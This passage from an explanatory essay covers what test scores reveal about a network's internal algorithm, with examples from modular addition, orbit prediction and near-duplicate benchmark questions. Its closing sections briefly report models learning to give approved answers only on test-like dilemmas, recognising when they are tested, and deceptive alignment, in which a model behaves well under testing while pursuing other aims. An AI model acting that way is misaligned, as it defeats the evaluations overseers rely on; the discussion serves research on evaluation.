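The standard also requires a known distribution of inputs. ARC chose a bell curve for the AlgZoo lists, but nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs or conversations. An estimate for a real model would need a learned description of its inputs, and errors in that description would carry over to the estimate. Christiano lists handling real-world data among ARC's most ambitious goals, and puts the chance of reaching those goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. ARC also assumes that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much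 harder than training the network. This is the riskier of its two main assumptions, and Christiano thinks it is more likely to be false than true.

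## What equal test scores leave undecided about the algorithm inside

ARC's standard requires someone to work through a network's weights to explain it. That is far more work than inferring the algorithm from test results would be, but a test score is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. Two networks that each classify 95% of pictures correctly can disagree on as many as one picture in ten, because their mistakes may fall on different pictures. Even networks that agree on every test picture may use different procedures. If two procedures give different answers on one input in 100,000, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the difference.

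### The clock and the pizza

Some algorithms work differently but give the same answer on every input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some did not seem to use the circle method that Nanda and colleagues had described. The paper calls that method the clock algorithm and the alternative the pizza algorithm.

Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle. To get 2 from 3 + 4 on the five-hour clock described earlier, the clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between them, (−0.25, −0.77), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 252 degrees. The other pairs that sum to 2, such as 1 and 1 or 0 and 2, have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines divide the disc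 into slices.

Finding a midpoint takes only addition, without the multiplication needed to add angles by the trigonometric identities. The pizza algorithm later needs an absolute value to treat opposite ends of a line alike, but ordinary units can compute this easily because $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$.

The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ a different score. For a circle with $w = 2\pi k/59$, the scores are

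$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the five-hour clock, the right answer gets a pizza score of 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, while the clock score is 1 for both. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and every candidate's pizza score is nearly zero. With 59 numbers and $k = 1$, this happens to numbers 29 apart, whose factor is 0.03. On the circle with $k = 2$, the same numbers have a factor of 0.999, so a network can avoid mistakes by using several circles.

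Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed, so that it could only add its two inputs. For the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula accounted for 75%. They also measured how similarly the scores respond to a small change in each number's representation. A network that uses only the sum of the two representations must respond identically to the same change in either one. The similarity was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one.

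The networks also differed when damaged. When the team left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on that distance. But if two undamaged networks answer all 3,481 pairs correctly, their answers cannot reveal whether they use the same algorithm.

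### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, each remainder narrows the candidates to a small set, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

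The theorem doesn't strictly apply to 59, which is prime. But a unit that follows a wave on one of the circles is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and this group can serve as a remainder. Another circle puts the numbers in a different order, so it groups them differently. The right answer is the one that scores well on all the circles.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a few circles are enough. Suppose a network adds modulo $n$ and uses $m$ circles with randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ if

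$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a probability of 90% and $\delta = 0.1$, five circles are enough for $n = 59$ and nine for $n = 5{,}900$. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Another experiment used $n = 66$. Because 66 is not prime, some frequencies produce exact remainder groups, and all the architectures favoured those frequencies.

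This is good evidence for a common plan. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search method with different data structures. But a description at that level leaves out details that matter for some purposes, such as predicting that a pizza network with one circle will fail on numbers that lie opposite each other.

Some of the same researchers went further in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). The team downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the inputs to the units after attention. For a group of units with the same frequency, two directions explained over 99% of the variation in both networks, and the points formed the same disc of midpoints, so the supposed clock network was also averaging. After training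 hundreds more networks, the team concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

That conclusion concerns an early stage of the computation. Zhong and colleagues found that the final scores of the two original networks still depend to very different degrees on the distance between the numbers. But the conclusion does cast doubt on one step of Nanda and colleagues' account, in which attention helps to multiply sines and cosines. Their experiments with removing frequencies can't show which algorithm a network uses, because both algorithms use the same frequencies. Modular addition is probably the most thoroughly studied task in the field, and researchers who have all the weights still disagree about how networks do it.

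### Similar representations and rival explanations

Large models trained separately often come to represent data in similar ways, which could make their algorithms easier to guess. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that representations converge as models improve, even between vision models and language models. For each picture in a set of captioned pictures, they found its nearest neighbours in a vision model's internal activity, and did the same for its caption in a language model. They then measured the fraction of neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest fraction was only about 0.16.

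Even if two networks represent their inputs identically, they may compute the answer by different steps. Zhong and colleagues' two networks both put the numbers on circles but differ in what they do next. A shared representation limits which algorithms are possible, but it doesn't determine which one a network uses.

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on simple yes/no functions so that a computer could list every candidate explanation. They looked for explanations in two ways. The first was to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret that circuit. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that correspond to its steps. An algorithm passes this second test if changing those parts alters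 the output in the way the algorithm implies.

The search did not lead to a unique explanation, whether it started from a circuit or from a candidate algorithm. Starting from a circuit, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm, several algorithms passed the causal test on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

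Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If a unit is active when at least one of two inputs is on, one researcher can label its activity "at least one is on" and another can label its silence "both are off", but they are describing the same step. Redundancy is more troublesome. If a network contains two groups of units that can each produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one may call it the mechanism and wrongly predict that disabling it will break the network.

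The networks in this study had very few possible inputs, so there were few cases where rival explanations could differ. A larger task has more such cases, but it also has vastly more candidate explanations, too many to list. The result shows that passing the usual causal tests is not enough to prove an explanation is the only one, but because larger tasks differ in both ways, we can't infer from it how ambiguous explanations of large models are.

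### Orbits without the law of gravity

For someone who only needs correct sums modulo 59, it doesn't matter which algorithm a network uses, because the task has no other inputs. Most tasks do. A generalization bound limits the average error only on inputs from the training distribution, so the results on other inputs depend on the algorithm the network learned. For example, the two cash registers agree on every sum in the table, but only the one that carries gives correct sums beyond it. Similarly, the two-spheres network did well on new points but not on mirrored copies of its training points.

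In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for such a difference in a model of planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between the sun and a planet is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this by training it a little further to output the force. A network that already computes orbits from forces should learn to do this from a few examples, but its force predictions were poor, even for our own solar system.

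The team then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to describe the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different absurd laws, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of them did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law each time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

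That comparison is a little unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it is almost impossible to infer from the planet's path. Even a network that used Newton's law to work out orbits could therefore misjudge the strength of the force. But such a network should have found that the force falls with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas has that form.

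Orbits can be predicted well without forces. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained those orbits with gravity. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, so the network could ignore differences between boards that didn't affect the next move.

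*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring bins were close together. The network had to learn this, but did so only roughly. The best linear readout of its representations accounted for about 86% of the variation in the true positions. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

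Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. What the networks then learned depended on how far back they could look. With a long stretch of the past available, they fitted an ellipse to the path and continued it, as Kepler would have done. When Liu and colleagues restricted attention to the most recent positions, the networks developed representations of force. Two positions are in fact enough for Newton's method. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$, and $\Delta t$ is the short time between steps, then

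$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

Here $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun.

On undisturbed orbits, a network predicts well whether it follows Newton's method or fits an ellipse to the planet's whole path. If a collision suddenly changes the planet's speed, a network that follows Newton's method needs only two positions from after the collision to predict correctly again. One that fits an ellipse would keep using points from the old orbit. Tests on undisturbed orbits would not reveal this difference.

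### Failures on nearly identical questions

A test can be more informative if it contains close variants of the same question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 sets of four questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The four questions in a set require the same skill and differ only in details such as names, order or layout. The team asked each of 18 language models every question six times.

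The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would be right every time if it tried each question in a set four times. For the same five models, the average was 86%.

Some drop is inevitable, because even rare errors add up over 16 tries. The distribution of the errors is better evidence of the models' methods. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If every try had the same independent chance of failing, it would get all 16 right in only 49% of sets, but it did so in 80.5%. Its mistakes are therefore concentrated on particular questions. They are much less concentrated in particular sets, since the figure would still be 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%, if failing one question had no bearing on the others in its set.

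A model that fails one question usually succeeds on its near-copies. Among the best 12 models, 61% to 85% of the four-question sets with any failure had failures on only one question. A model with no method for the task would tend to fail the whole set, and one with a fully general method would not fail because the layout changed. Different models also often fail the same question. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one particular question, and the 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries. The other three questions had only 11 failures combined.

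These results don't prove that the models lack general methods. People know how to do tasks such as counting mugs, yet they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models. Misreading a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers, and that can happen before a model applies a sound method. The clearest evidence that general methods are missing comes from the 8% of wrong answers in which a model missed the altered detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise. On the familiar version, a model that recalled the answer and one that worked it out would give the same response.

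The questions are also unusually hard for models, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. An ordinary benchmark would hide most of this because it combines all its results into one total. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 21 visual abilities, likewise found that models with similar totals can have quite different strengths. GPT-6 Astra ranked first or tied for first in 14 of the abilities, but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours.

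### Training on cases like the test

A test score is an even poorer guide when developers have trained a model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, describes an attempt to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training the models directly on similar dilemmas improved their scores, but they did no better in separate audits of their behaviour.

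At least two rules could explain the improved scores. A model could have learned to act well in general, or only to give the approved response to dilemmas of this kind. The audits used different situations, where these rules lead to different behaviour, and the results fit the narrower rule better.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked less like the test. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A good score doesn't show what steps the model follows, but it is stronger evidence of a general rule if the training examples didn't resemble the test, because a narrow rule learned from those examples probably wouldn't have raised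 the score.

### How far behaviour can reveal the algorithm

The audits revealed the narrow rule without anyone examining the model's internals. Testing behaviour can therefore rule out some algorithms, if someone thinks of inputs on which the candidates produce different outputs. A random test set is a poor source of such inputs, and for the orbit networks a single collision would be more useful than a large number of ordinary orbits.

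If two algorithms always give the same answers, testing them on more inputs can't tell them apart. To distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition, researchers had to examine the scores the network uses to choose its answers, or change the network itself. Vafa and colleagues instead train a network further and observe what it learns easily. This method doesn't require looking inside the network, but it can reveal differences that its original answers don't show.

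Researchers could measure how much behaviour reveals in practice. They could train several hundred networks on a task with more than one workable method, such as predicting orbits, and keep those with equal test scores. One team could query the networks without limit, and another would also get the weights. Both would then predict how each network responds to collisions, passing stars or a heavier sun, before anyone ran those cases. If the first team did as well as the second, behaviour would be enough for most purposes on that task. If the second team did clearly better, that would show that the weights contain usable information about unfamiliar inputs that queries miss. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would show whether that advantage persists as the weights become harder to read.

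Unlike orbit networks, language models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or testing while pursuing other aims. Even with well-chosen questions, testers may be unable to tell whether such a model follows a general rule or the rule "behave well when tested", since every question they ask is part of a test.
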